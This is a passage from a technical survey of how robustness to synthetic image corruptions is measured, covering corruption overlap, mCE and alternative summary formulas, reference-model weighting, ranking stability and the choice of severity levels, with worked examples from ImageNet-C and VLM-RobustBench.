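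Laugros and colleagues call the models' greater robustness to blur than to brightness "a direct consequence" of the imbalance, which is a stronger claim than the evidence allows. According to Rusak and colleagues, a standard ResNet-50 gets 76.1% of clean images right and still gets 68.0% right when the brightness changes, so brightness left little room for improvement. About three quarters of ANT3x3's gain on the overlapping set comes from the three noises, which resemble its training images, and much less comes from the blurs. The explanation fits AugMix better, which gains 14 points of CE on the blurs and 3 on brightness.

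The results of Rusak and colleagues also show a second kind of hidden weight, which comes from how much scores vary between models. Across their 13 models, CE ranges from 37 to 80 on Gaussian noise but only from 53 to 59 on brightness. Each corruption makes up a fifteenth of the mCE, so Gaussian noise can separate two models by almost 3 points of mCE and brightness by at most 0.4. A corruption on which all models do about equally well has little effect on the ranking, whatever its nominal weight.

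The last two columns of the table show a different flaw in ImageNet-C, which doesn't test for border or obstruction at all because neither overlaps with any of its corruptions. Border covers the edges of the image with a uniform strip 10 to 45 pixels wide, and obstruction puts a uniform square somewhere in the image. DeepAugment has the best ImageNet-C score of the five models and the worst score on both of these corruptions. Kendall's tau between the ImageNet-C and border rankings is −0.6, with eight of the ten pairs of models inverted.

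Laugros and colleagues suggest adding a corruption to a list only if it does not overlap with any already on it, but their next study gives a reason not to apply that rule strictly.

### Forty corruptions in six categories

In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) started from 40 candidate corruptions and calculated the overlapping score of every pair. Each corruption's 40 scores form its profile, and a clustering algorithm put corruptions with similar profiles into the same category. The researchers increased the number of categories until the average correlation between profiles in the same category passed 0.5, which happened at six categories.

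Five of the categories are easy to name: spatial transformations, blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained artifacts (including several noises) and colour distortions. The sixth contains varied corruptions that overlap much less with each other, and Laugros and colleagues expect that a longer list of candidate corruptions would have split it up.

The results so far rested on small networks that they had trained themselves. As a check, they measured how much accuracy 21 existing models, from ResNet-18 to a large ResNeXt pretrained on web images, lost under each corruption. If the categories are meaningful, a model that loses little under one corruption should also lose little under others in the same category. Across the 21 models, the correlation between accuracy losses under two corruptions averaged 0.67 when both came from the same category and 0.10 when they came from different categories.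 This is good evidence for the categories, because these models were not used to create them.

### Which lists predict natural shifts

A category is useful to a tester if it helps to build a list that says something about real images. Laugros and colleagues used five image collections that nobody had corrupted artificially:

- ImageNet-V2, a repeat of the original collection process
- ImageNet-A, photographs that ResNet-50 models get wrong
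- ImageNet-R, paintings, sculptures and other renditions
- ImageNet-Sketch, drawings
- ObjectNet, objects at unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds

They drew 1,000 random lists of corruptions for each combination of a number of categories and a number of corruptions per category. For each list, they correlated the 21 models' average accuracy loss on the list with their accuracy loss on each of the five natural collections. The table shows these correlations, averaged over the lists and the collections.

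| List | Corruptions | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 categories, 3 corruptions each | 6 | 0.668 |
| 3 categories, 2 each | 6 | 0.694 |
| 6 categories, 1 each | 6 | 0.716 |
| 4 categories, 3 each | 12 | 0.720 |
| 6 categories, 2 each | 12 | 0.740 |
| 6 categories, 3 each | 18 | 0.748 |
| 6 categories, very unequal | 12 | 0.680 |
| ImageNet-C | 15 | 0.702 |

Among benchmarks of six corruptions, covering more categories raises the correlation with robustness to natural shifts from 0.668 to 0.716. Six corruptions from six different categories predict this robustness slightly better than the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C.

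To test the effect of balance, Laugros and colleagues took lists with two corruptions per category and swapped members so that some categories grew and others shrank. One swap, which leaves one category with three corruptions and another with one, lowered the average correlation only from 0.740 to 0.738. The most unequal lists averaged 0.680. They must have had seven corruptions from one category and one from each of the other five, since only that split gives the reported spread.

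Going from one to three corruptions per category also raises the correlation, from 0.716 to 0.748, even though the added corruptions overlap with those already in the list. Corruptions in a category are related but not interchangeable, so a strict ban on overlap would be a mistake. Laugros and colleagues also published one fixed list, ImageNet-Syn2Nat, which they chose because its categories had the least internal overlap among the 18-corruption lists. Its average correlation is 0.748, the same as that of random lists of its type.

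These differences are modest, and a correlation from only 21 models is imprecise. For a value of 0.7, the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.9. The comparison between lists is more reliable because every list was evaluated on the same models, but there was no sixth natural collection on which to confirm the three rules. ImageNet-V2 is an exception, since ImageNet-C predicts it better than the balanced 18-corruption lists do (0.857 against 0.785). Laugros and colleagues leave the reason open.

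### How far the validation can be trusted

A more serious doubt is that all these correlations may partly reflect clean accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models and found that clean accuracy alone predicts accuracy on ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly for ordinary models. They therefore defined effective robustness as a model's accuracy on shifted images beyond what its clean accuracy predicts. By this measure, robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to ImageNet-V2. They added that averaging many corruptions doesn't produce a general measure of robustness.

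The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Laugros and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy, and say the clean accuracies of the models they compared were similar enough. Still, some of their 0.7 may arise because some models are better all round. If so, the ordering of the lists could hold even if the lists predict little about robustness itself.

None of the five natural collections consists of photographs taken in bad weather or with a shaky camera, the conditions that ImageNet-C imitates. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, made a closer match with models that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared performance on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions with performance on real scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The average over all 15 had a correlation of 0.759 with the real conditions.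 For single corruptions the match was uneven:

- artificial snow and real snow: 0.867
- artificial frost and real fog: 0.680
- artificial fog and real fog: 0.349
- artificial brightness and real night: 0.270

Performance on synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than performance on synthetic fog did. A corruption's name is apparently a poor guide to the real conditions it represents, so a tester choosing corruptions for foggy roads should check the choice against real fog.

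The order of two models can change between artificial and real corruptions. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested video models on questions about driving scenes. MiniCPM-V 4.5 beat Cosmos-Reason2, a model of the same size, in artificial rain, snow, darkness and fog, but lost to it in all four real conditions. In artificial rain, MiniCPM-V 4.5 scored 64.3% and Cosmos-Reason2 scored 60.8%. The real videos came from different sources and had different questions, so the weather may not be the only cause of the reversal.

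### The same problem on language-model leaderboards

Overlap is easier to study where thousands of models have scores. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, analysed the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked 4,576 language models by their average on six benchmarks. Two of the six, the reasoning collection BBH and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, order the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Sha and Zhao summarise this kind of redundancy with the "effective dimensionality" of a set of scores:

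```
ED = (sum of v_i)^2 / (sum of v_i^2)
```

Here v_i is the variance along the i-th independent direction in the scores. ED is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and 6 if six directions share it equally. The leaderboard's six benchmarks have an ED of 1.7.

Removing MMLU-Pro should change the ranking little, and Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings is indeed 0.946, meaning that fewer than 3% of model pairs swap order. Nine of the top ten models stay in the top ten, but the leader drops to fourth place, and 1,477 models, about a third of the total, move by more than 100 places. With so many models packed closely together, the winner can change even when tau is near 1, and most readers of a leaderboard look at the winner.

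Sha and Zhao conclude that which benchmarks go into the average matters more than their weights. The best choice of four benchmarks out of six reproduces the full ranking with a tau of 0.943, and the worst with a tau of 0.764. But in 10,000 trials with random weights, the leader changed 38% of the time, or 12% when the weights stayed close to equal. Leaving a benchmark out amounts to giving it a weight of zero, so it is mainly a larger change in weight.

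Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy*, found larger ranking shifts on 12 benchmarks for robotics and spatial reasoning. When they merged two pairs of near-duplicate benchmarks into one column each, 22 of 51 models moved by three or more places. They don't present the new ranking as the correct one, because "collapsing pairs is itself a choice", and the same is true of the recalculated mCE above.

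### Overlap for which models?

All these corrections depend on knowing which tests overlap, and which tests appear to overlap can change with the models included. Sha and Zhao found that scores on a mathematics benchmark and a multi-step reasoning benchmark had a correlation of −0.64 across 188 well-known models but about +0.5 across all 4,576. Much of the reversal comes from model size, because the full collection ranges from very small to very large models and large models do better on both benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which nearly any two benchmarks look related when the group of models is small and uniform.

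A high correlation also doesn't prove that two tests measure the same thing. Models may do well on both because the same training recipes improve both, and a new recipe could raise scores on one but not the other. A tester who had dropped one of the two as redundant would then miss the difference. Navasardyan and Davtyan found that about half of the overlap among their benchmarks came from general ability, which would show up in almost any pair of tests.

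The overlapping score avoids part of this problem because it comes from an experiment. Laugros and colleagues changed the training images and measured the effect, so differences between models in size or general quality can't create the overlap. But the score depends on the network and what it has already learned. The denominator of T is the benefit of training on the test corruption itself. The web-trained models for which Li and colleagues built LAION-C were already trained on most of these corruptions, so they may get almost no such benefit, which would make the ratio unstable or meaningless. Categories measured on a ResNet-18 in 2021 may therefore not apply to those models.

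The overlap between corruptions also depends on how it is measured. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) compares the errors that a single model makes under each corruption, and reports an average correlation of only 0.32 within a selection of the standard corruptions. This correlation measures whether two corruptions hurt the same predictions, while Laugros and colleagues group corruptions by whether the same models resist them, so a pair can overlap by one measure but not the other.

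Duplicates can also be worth keeping, because some corruptions occur more often than others. A security camera in a dark car park produces a lot of noise and little motion blur, so a test with three noise corruptions and one blur may match its images better than a test that weights noise and blur equally. Balancing the categories is a reasonable default when the tester doesn't know the eventual use, and the results on natural collections modestly support it. A tester who does know the use can do better by stating the weights openly, since readers can't tell from a plain average whether three kinds of noise were included on purpose. In the invented test, N is a better choice than B for the car park only if noise accounts for more than 62.5% of the degraded images.

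## One set of results, several summary formulas: nine vision-language models in 2026

After choosing a list of corruptions, a tester still has to choose a formula that combines the results into one number. Different formulas can rank the models differently even when every error rate stays the same. *VLM-RobustBench*, from March 2026, illustrates this by reporting several summaries of the same runs.

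It tests vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and reply in text. The main comparison covers nine: three sizes of Qwen3-VL from Alibaba, three of InternVL3.5 from Shanghai AI Laboratory, two of Molmo2 from the Allen Institute for AI, and one Gemma 3 from Google. The size in each model's name is in billions of parameters.

Each model answered 869 multiple-choice questions sampled from MMBench, which mostly tests what a model can see, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which requires specialist knowledge and reasoning. Of the 49 corruptions, 42 had three severity levels and seven were on-off changes, such as turning the picture upside down, which gives 42 × 3 + 7 = 133 settings. The researchers fixed the random seed for each picture, so all nine models saw the same corrupted images. The models also answered every question once without the picture.

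### The measures and the questions they answer

Write A_clean for accuracy on the unmodified pictures, A_none for accuracy without any picture, and A_k for accuracy in setting k.

```
drop(k)             = A_clean - A_k
worst-case drop     = largest drop(k) over the 133 settings
severe-failure rate = share of the 133 settings where drop(k) > 0.1 * A_clean
RCE(k)              = drop(k) / (A_clean - A_none)
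mRCE                = average of RCE(k) over the 133 settings
```

The denominator of relative corruption error (RCE) is the model's "visual gain", the part of its accuracy that comes from seeing the picture. An RCE of 100% means that the damage cancels the whole gain. RCE is a different measure from the relative CE of Hendrycks and Dietterich.

The fifth measure is mCE, calculated with the ImageNet-C formula. The reference model is the one with the lowest clean accuracy, which is Gemma-3-12B on MMBench and Molmo2-8B on MMMU-Pro.

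These formulas measure different things. The mCE estimates how many mistakes a model makes on damaged pictures, compared with the reference. The mRCE measures how much of the model's visual gain the damage removes, regardless of how good the model was to begin with. Worst-case drop is the accuracy lost at the single most harmful setting. The severe-failure rate counts equally all settings that remove more than a tenth of the model's accuracy.

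Here are the MMBench results, with ranks in brackets. Lower is better in every column except the first.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | mRCE (%) | Worst-case drop (points) | Severe-failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7 (1) | 62.9 (1) | 3.5 (1) | 29.4 (2=) | 3.8 (1=) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2 (2) | 70.8 (2) | 5.2 (4) | 30.2 (4) | 5.3 (5) |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4 (5=) | 77.5 (3) | 3.9 (2) | 26.3 (1) | 3.8 (1=) |
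| Molmo2-8B | 88.4 (5=) | 78.2 (4) | 4.4 (3) | 33.9 (9) | 4.5 (3=) |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5 (4) | 79.2 (5) | 5.5 (5) | 33.1 (8) | 4.5 (3=) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1 (3) | 81.2 (6) | 6.5 (8) | 31.7 (6) | 8.3 (6=) |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6 (7) | 92.0 (7) | 6.0 (6) | 29.4 (2=) | 9.0 (8) |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3 (8) | 98.3 (8) | 7.7 (9) | 30.5 (5) | 9.8 (9) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3 (9) | 100.0 (9) | 6.4 (7) | 32.1 (7) | 8.3 (6=) |

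Molmo2-8B ranks third by mRCE, fourth by mCE and last by worst-case drop. Kendall's tau is 0.72 between the mCE and mRCE rankings, which mostly agree, but only 0.19 between the mCE and worst-case drop rankings.

The mCE column mostly reflects clean accuracy. Multiplying each model's mRCE by its visual gain gives its average drop in accuracy, which runs from 1.7 points for Qwen3-VL-30B to 3.5 for InternVL3.5-4B. Clean accuracy varies by 5.4 points, three times as much as the drop does. Subtracting the average drop from clean accuracy gives average accuracy on damaged pictures, which ranks the nine models in exactly the same order as mCE. Dividing by Gemma's errors therefore doesn't affect the order on MMBench.

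According to the paper's commentary, the InternVL3.5 models have better relative scores than their mCE suggests. But in its table they rank sixth, eighth and ninth by mRCE, and the table is the more reliable source.

The two averages also weight the corruptions differently. The mCE averages over 49 corruptions and the mRCE over 133 settings, so the seven on-off changes have 14% of the weight in the mCE and 5% in the mRCE. Two of these changes, turning the picture upside down and inverting its colours, lower scores by an average of 10.3 and 10.1 points.

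### A worst case that hangs on one corruption

Most of the 133 settings in *VLM-RobustBench* do little harm, but three of them account for about a fifth of the average loss on MMBench. An average can hide severe failures like these, so *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* takes the maximum over its eight kinds of fault.

The weakness of a maximum is that it throws away everything else. For all nine models, the worst setting on MMBench is the same one: "upsample", a resampling operation, at its highest level. Ranking by worst-case drop therefore means ranking by a single setting. If the test had left out upsampling, the worst setting for every model would have been strong elastic distortion, and the ranking would have looked like this:

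| Model | Drop from upsampling | Rank | Drop from elastic distortion | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 26.3 | 1 | 25.8 | 7 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 29.4 | 2= | 23.2 | 1 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 29.4 | 2= | 24.7 | 4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.2 | 4 | 27.0 | 8 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 30.5 | 5 | 25.3 | 5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 31.7 | 6 | 28.8 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.1 | 7 | 23.4 | 2 |
| Molmo2-4B | 33.1 | 8 | 23.9 | 3 |
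| Molmo2-8B | 33.9 | 9 | 25.6 | 6 |

Tau between these two rankings is 0.03, so they are almost unrelated. Some gaps are small enough that the choice of questions could affect the order, but removing one of the 49 corruptions drops Qwen3-VL-4B from first to seventh. The worst-case column is probably irrelevant to anyone whose software never enlarges images like this.

The model with the largest drop doesn't necessarily have the lowest score. Under strong upsampling, Molmo2-8B falls furthest, to 54.5%, but Gemma-3-12B ends up lower, at 53.2%, because it started lower.

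The forecasting benchmark handles this by reporting the clean error, the error under the worst fault, and the ratio of the second to the first. On data from an electricity transformer, a different model ranks first on each. Dividing by a model's own clean error removes the need for a reference model, but it favors models that already do poorly on clean data. Chronos-2, a large pretrained forecaster, has the second-lowest ratio on two of the four datasets, although its clean error on those two is no better than that of a rule that repeats the last value. AlexNet ranks first by relative mCE for the same reason.

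### The same formula on another set of questions

InternVL3.5-14B ranks seventh by mCE on MMBench but first on MMMU-Pro, where it scores 85.0 against 89.0 for Qwen3-VL-30B. *VLM-RobustBench* breaks mCE down into ten categories of corruption, and InternVL3.5-14B is seventh in all ten on MMBench and first in all ten on MMMU-Pro, so no weighting of the categories could make the two results agree. Both benchmarks use the same corruptions. The difference comes from the questions, since InternVL3.5-14B has the highest clean accuracy of the nine models on MMMU-Pro (42.0%). Tau between the two mCE rankings is 0.19.

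On MMMU-Pro, the other measures can mislead. Qwen3-VL-4B has the best mRCE there, −6.8%, meaning that damaged pictures slightly improved its answers. But the model answers 31.5% of the questions correctly with an undamaged picture and 24.4% without one, a visual gain of only 7.1 points. Damaged pictures raise its accuracy by about half a point on average, or about three questions out of 532, and dividing that by the small visual gain makes the improvement look substantial. Its accuracy on damaged pictures averages about 32%, compared with about 41% for InternVL3.5-14B, which ranks only fifth by mRCE.

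The severe-failure rate also changes meaning between benchmarks, because a tenth of clean accuracy is about nine points on MMBench but only three or four on MMMU-Pro. Gemma-3-12B's rates of 8.3% on MMBench and 27.1% on MMMU-Pro therefore include failures of different sizes.

A comparison outside the main nine shows that a model can lose more accuracy than another and still perform better on damaged pictures. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version that reasons at length before it answers, gets 50.0% of the clean MMMU-Pro questions right and loses 3.8 points on average and 23.1 in the worst setting. The ordinary 8B model starts at 35.2% and loses about half a point on average and 9.0 at worst. The reasoning version is less robust by either measure of loss, but most users would presumably prefer it because it is about 11 points more accurate on damaged pictures on average.

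### Harm does not always follow the severity level

All of these formulas combine results from different severity levels, but a low level of one corruption can do more harm than a high level of another. On MMBench, glass blur at its lowest level lowers scores by 8.1 points on average. That is about five times the 1.6-point drop from darkening the picture to a tenth of its brightness, which is the highest level of that corruption.

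A higher severity level can also do less damage within one corruption. Glass blur lowers the scores of the three Qwen models by 7.0, 5.6 and 4.1 points at the low, middle and high levels, and those of the InternVL models by 9.8, 8.3 and 7.1. The blur gets wider as the level rises, which may smooth over some of the pixels that glass blur shuffles, but the researchers don't test an explanation.

A violation occurs when a model's score drops more at one severity level than at the next one up. Violations occur in 30% of the combinations of model and corruption on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat, because many corruptions lower the score by less than a point and a difference of one question is enough for a violation. Averaged over corruptions, harm on MMBench does rise with severity, and mean RCE is 1.6%, 4.0% and 9.7% at successive levels.

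The highest severity level makes up a third of the settings but over half of the mRCE. By worst-case drop, Molmo2-8B ranks last of the nine models across all levels but second at the lowest level alone, where it loses 6.3 points against 6.1 for Qwen3-VL-30B.

### When the reference model decides the order

The mCE also depends on a reference model, separate from the models being compared. Suppose two testers measure the error rates below for models A and B on two corruptions, but use different reference models.

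| | Error on corruption 1 | Error on corruption 2 | Score, reference errors 40% and 80% | Score, reference errors 80% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 60% | 0.625 | 0.725 |
| Model B | 30% | 45% | 0.656 | 0.638 |

A wins with the first reference and B with the second. Writing r1 and r2 for the reference's errors, the difference between the scores is:

```
score(A) - score(B) = 1/2 * [ (20 - 30)/r1 + (60 - 45)/r2 ]
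```

A is 10 points better on the first corruption and 15 points worse on the second. Each corruption is weighted by one divided by the reference model's error on it (r1 for the first, r2 for the second), so A wins only if 10/r1 is greater than 15/r2. This happens when the reference makes more than 1.5 times as many errors on the second corruption as on the first. Anyone who chooses a reference model is therefore also choosing the weights, usually without meaning to.

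*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists the errors needed to calculate each corruption's weight when AlexNet is the reference. Compared with a plain average of error rates, dividing by AlexNet's errors lowers the combined weight of the three noises from 20% to 17% and raises that of brightness, JPEG compression and elastic distortion, on which AlexNet does best, from 20% to 26%.

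The choice of reference can change which of two models ranks higher only when each is better on some corruptions, as in *uTHCD-C*, where GoogLeNet leads EfficientNet by 18.5 points under Gaussian noise and trails it by 20 under altered contrast. On those two corruptions alone, EfficientNet ranks higher if the reference makes at least 93% as many errors under noise as under contrast, and otherwise GoogLeNet does. Over the full list, with VGG16-BN as the reference, EfficientNet has an mCE of 0.91 and GoogLeNet 0.98, each with a spread of 0.16 across five splits of the data. VGG16-BN scores 1.00 with a spread of zero because it is compared with itself, so its spread doesn't measure how steady it is.

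*VLM-RobustBench* uses the least accurate model as the reference. If someone adds a weaker tenth model, it becomes the reference, the weights change, and two of the original nine could swap ranks even though neither has changed.

### The geometric mean and its price

Computer engineers met this problem in the 1980s, when they compared machines by dividing each machine's running times by those of a reference machine. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, argued that the arithmetic mean of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions and recommended the geometric mean, which multiplies n ratios together and takes the n-th root. For error rates:

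```
G(A) = [ (E(A,1)/r1) * (E(A,2)/r2) ]^(1/2)
     = [ E(A,1) * E(A,2) ]^(1/2) / [ r1 * r2 ]^(1/2)

G(A) / G(B) = [ E(A,1) * E(A,2) ]^(1/2) / [ E(B,1) * E(B,2) ]^(1/2)
```

The reference's errors appear only in a denominator that A's and B's scores share, so they cancel when we compare the two. In the example, A scores 0.612 and B 0.650 with the first reference, and 0.548 and 0.581 with the second. A's score is 6% lower, and therefore better, with both references.

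But on 100 images of each corruption, A gets 80 wrong in total and B gets 75. A has the lower geometric mean because the comparison depends only on the ratios between their error rates. A makes a third fewer mistakes than B on the first corruption and a third more on the second, and 2/3 × 4/3 is less than 1. Cutting errors from 2% to 1% therefore lowers the score as much as cutting them from 60% to 30%. A model with no errors on one corruption would get a perfect score of zero whatever it did on the others.

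Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, called the geometric mean "consistently wrong". He took three processors from Fleming and Wallace's own paper and gave two programs 60% and 40% of the workload. The weighted average times were 28, 38 and 32, so the second processor was the slowest, but it was the fastest by the weighted geometric mean (26.4, 23.0 and 30.3). Smith advised adding up the times before dividing by the reference's total, because users wait for the total time.

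For corruptions, this means adding up a model's errors over the whole list and then dividing by the reference's sum. B then beats A with either reference, scoring 0.625 to A's 0.667 with the first and 0.577 to 0.615 with the second. CE does this within each corruption, but mCE then averages the ratios across corruptions, which Smith warned against. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) gives an mCE formula that divides separately at every severity level, which can rank models differently from the original.

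Smith's argument, however, depends on knowing the workload. His sum is meaningful because the two programs take up 60% and 40% of the work. A plain sum of errors over ImageNet-C treats impulse noise and fog as equally common, which nobody has measured. It also loses the adjustment for difficulty, which was the reason for dividing by AlexNet's errors. Adding before dividing removes the influence of the reference model, but it doesn't settle how much weight each corruption should get.

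### Weights from the intended use

Drenkow and colleagues make this criticism of mCE directly. Real conditions differ widely in how often they occur and how much a mistake costs, and the usual formulas give them all the same weight. A tester who knows the intended use can write both factors into the score:

```
expected cost(f) = sum over conditions c of  frequency(c) * cost of a mistake(c) * E(f,c)
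```

The conditions should include clean images, since they will be the most common in most uses. With only the two corruptions from the example, and mistakes equally serious under both, A is the better choice if more than 60% of the images have the first corruption. If a mistake under the second corruption is three times as serious, the threshold rises to 82%.

The frequencies are hard to find. Drenkow and colleagues suggest estimating them from information stored with the images, such as the time of day, the location and the camera's calibration. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the possible inputs into small cells and estimate how robust the classifier is in each. They then weight the cells by how often each kind of input occurs in the application, which they call its "operational profile".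 This gives a probability of misclassification per input, with a confidence level. That is much closer to what a user wants to know than an mCE, but they demonstrated the method only on simplified cases.

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* leaves fault frequencies to each user and says that its scores can't certify safety. Taking the worst case is reasonable when the frequencies are unknown, because the largest drop is the highest weighted average drop that any weights could give. But that average puts all the weight on one condition, which the user may never meet.

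### How much the order depends on the weights

If a tester can't justify exact weights, the next best thing is to find out whether reasonable changes to them would alter the ranking. Chen and Jagadish (2026), in *The General Stability of Ranking*, provide a measure for rankings that come from weighted sums, such as league tables of universities:

```
exact stability   = share of acceptable weights that give exactly the reported ranking
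general stability = average, over acceptable weights, of exp( -distance to the reported ranking )
```

The user chooses how to measure the distance between rankings. The measure can count inverted pairs, give more weight to changes near the top, or compare only the winners. An identical ranking gets a credit of 1, and a very different one gets a credit close to 0.

Exact stability is often too strict a requirement. In one case, 30 universities are scored on eight attributes, and only ten of two million random sets of weights reproduced the full equal-weight ranking. Yet the same five universities stayed in the top five 69% of the time, and at least four of them did 98% of the time. General stability is 0.99 when the distance between rankings gives more weight to the top places.

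The same idea works for corruptions, with models in place of universities and categories of corruption in place of attributes. On MMBench, Qwen3-VL-30B has the lowest mCE in all ten categories and Qwen3-VL-8B the second lowest, so no category weights can dislodge either of them. The middle of the table is less secure. Molmo2-8B trails Qwen3-VL-4B by 0.7 points overall but leads it by 2.2 points on weather, which has 10% of the weight. Suppose that we raise the weight of weather and keep the other categories in proportion:

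| Weight of weather | Order of places 3 to 6 |
|---|---|
| below 31% | Qwen3-VL-4B, Molmo2-8B, Molmo2-4B, InternVL3.5-8B |
| 31% to 51% | Molmo2-8B, Qwen3-VL-4B, Molmo2-4B, InternVL3.5-8B |
| 51% to 78% | Molmo2-8B, Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL3.5-8B, Molmo2-4B |
| above 78% | Molmo2-8B, InternVL3.5-8B, Qwen3-VL-4B, Molmo2-4B |

The other five places never change. If all weights for weather from 0 to 100% count equally, the exact stability of the published order is 0.31. General stability is about 0.43 when the distance is the number of inverted pairs, and 1 when the distance is based only on the winner. All three figures are correct, so a stability figure means little unless the tester names the distance. Chen and Jagadish found the same dependence on the distance in real data. Across 420 rankings, exact stability had a rank correlation of only about 0.25 to 0.28 with general stability under three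 other distances.

The method also covers changes of reference model, since those change the weights. It doesn't cover the worst-case drop, which isn't a weighted sum with fixed weights, and it takes the error rates as given. It can't show which ranking is right, because a stable ranking may still rest on the wrong corruptions. A tester can use it to state a range of acceptable weights instead of defending a single set. For example, someone choosing a model for an outdoor camera might accept any weight for weather between 10% and 30%, and the nine models keep their published mCE order throughout that range.

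## Severity levels: their range, spacing and meaning

Every formula so far takes the error rates as given. Those rates come from particular severity levels, and a tester who picks other levels can get the opposite order from the same two models. Suppose that the strength x of a corruption runs from 0 (no damage) to 1, and that the models' accuracy, in percent, falls in straight lines:

```
A(x) = 90 - 60x
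B(x) = 80 - 40x
```

Model A starts 10 points ahead of model B but loses accuracy faster, so the lines cross at a corruption strength of x = 0.5, where both models get 60% of the images right. Two testers each correctly measure average accuracy over five strengths, which they label levels 1 to 5. One uses strengths from 0.1 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1 and reports 72% for A and 68% for B. The other uses 0.5 to 0.9 and reports 48% for A and 52% for B.

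Two grids with the same range can also give different results. Five evenly spaced levels from 0.1 to 0.9 give a tie at 60%. Levels at 0.10, 0.17, 0.30, 0.52 and 0.90, each about 1.7 times the one before, put A ahead by two points. Because the lines are straight, the comparison depends only on the grid's average strength, and A wins whenever that average is below 0.5.

No grid can change the order if one model's curve stays above the other's at every strength. A's lead on any grid is the average of A(x) − B(x) over the levels, which is positive if every difference is positive. If B's accuracy were 80 − 55x, the lines would meet only at x = 2, beyond the end of the scale, and A would win on every grid. If the curves cross within the scale, a grid with a single level just below the crossing gives the opposite order from one with a single level just above it.

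This rule covers a single corruption. With several corruptions, the choice of severity levels can decide the ranking even when no curves cross. Suppose A leads B by 20x points at noise strength x and trails by 5 points at every strength of blur. If the noise levels average 0.2, A leads by 4 points on noise and trails by 5 on blur, so B ranks higher overall. If they average 0.4, A leads by 8 points on noise and ranks higher.

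Researchers who study deliberate attacks have the same problem with attack sizes. They usually report how well a classifier does when an attacker may change each image by one fixed distance. Göpfert and Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, called such results "point-wise" measures and proposed a curve over all attack sizes instead. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, used these curves to argue that point-wise measures miss properties needed for a reliable comparison. They also found that a small change for one data set can be a large one for another, so the attack size has to suit the data.

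A model's accuracy under attack can't improve as the allowed change gets larger, because an attacker with a larger allowance can still make any smaller change. Accuracy can improve as a corruption gets more severe, as it did for some vision-language models under heavier glass blur.

### A scale of visual change

A curve needs a horizontal axis, and the parameters of a corruption make a poor one. Brightening a photograph that is already bright hides the object in it, while the same change to a dark photograph can reveal it. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, therefore measure the damage in the picture itself:

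```
visual change v = max(0, 1 - VIF(original, corrupted))
```

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an image-quality metric that estimates how much of the information in the original a person could still extract from the corrupted copy. It uses statistical models of photographs, the damage and human vision. A visual change of 0 means no loss of quality, and 1 means that all the visual information is gone. In one example, a photograph with a trace of frost has a visual change of 0.005, and two versions with heavier frost have values of 0.71 and 0.96.

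The test then has four steps:

1. Draw a random image and a random parameter value from the corruption's whole range. Corrupt the image, and record its visual change and whether the model labels it correctly. Do this for 50,000 images.
2. Sort the results into 40 bins by visual change and calculate the accuracy in each bin.
3. Fit a smooth curve that never rises, starting from the model's clean accuracy.
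4. Take the area under the curve from v = 0 to v = 1. The axis has length 1, so the area is the average accuracy when every degree of visual change counts equally.

Shen and colleagues used the bins to check how much of the scale ImageNet-C covers, counting a bin as covered if it has at least 20 images. The table compares ImageNet-C with their own test images on the nine corruptions that both include.

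| Corruption | Covered by ImageNet-C (%) | Covered by random parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59.0 | 100.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 56.4 | 97.4 |
| Defocus blur | 53.8 | 92.3 |
| Shot noise | 46.2 | 59.0 |
| Frost | 43.6 | 100.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6 | 87.2 |
| Impulse noise | 38.5 | 64.1 |
| Motion blur | 33.3 | 97.4 |
| Glass blur | 33.3 | 94.9 |

ImageNet-C covers between 33% and 59% of the visual-change scale, even though it has five times as many images per corruption. Its defocus blur images all have a visual change between 0.2 and 0.8, and almost all of its Gaussian noise images are at 0.5 or above.

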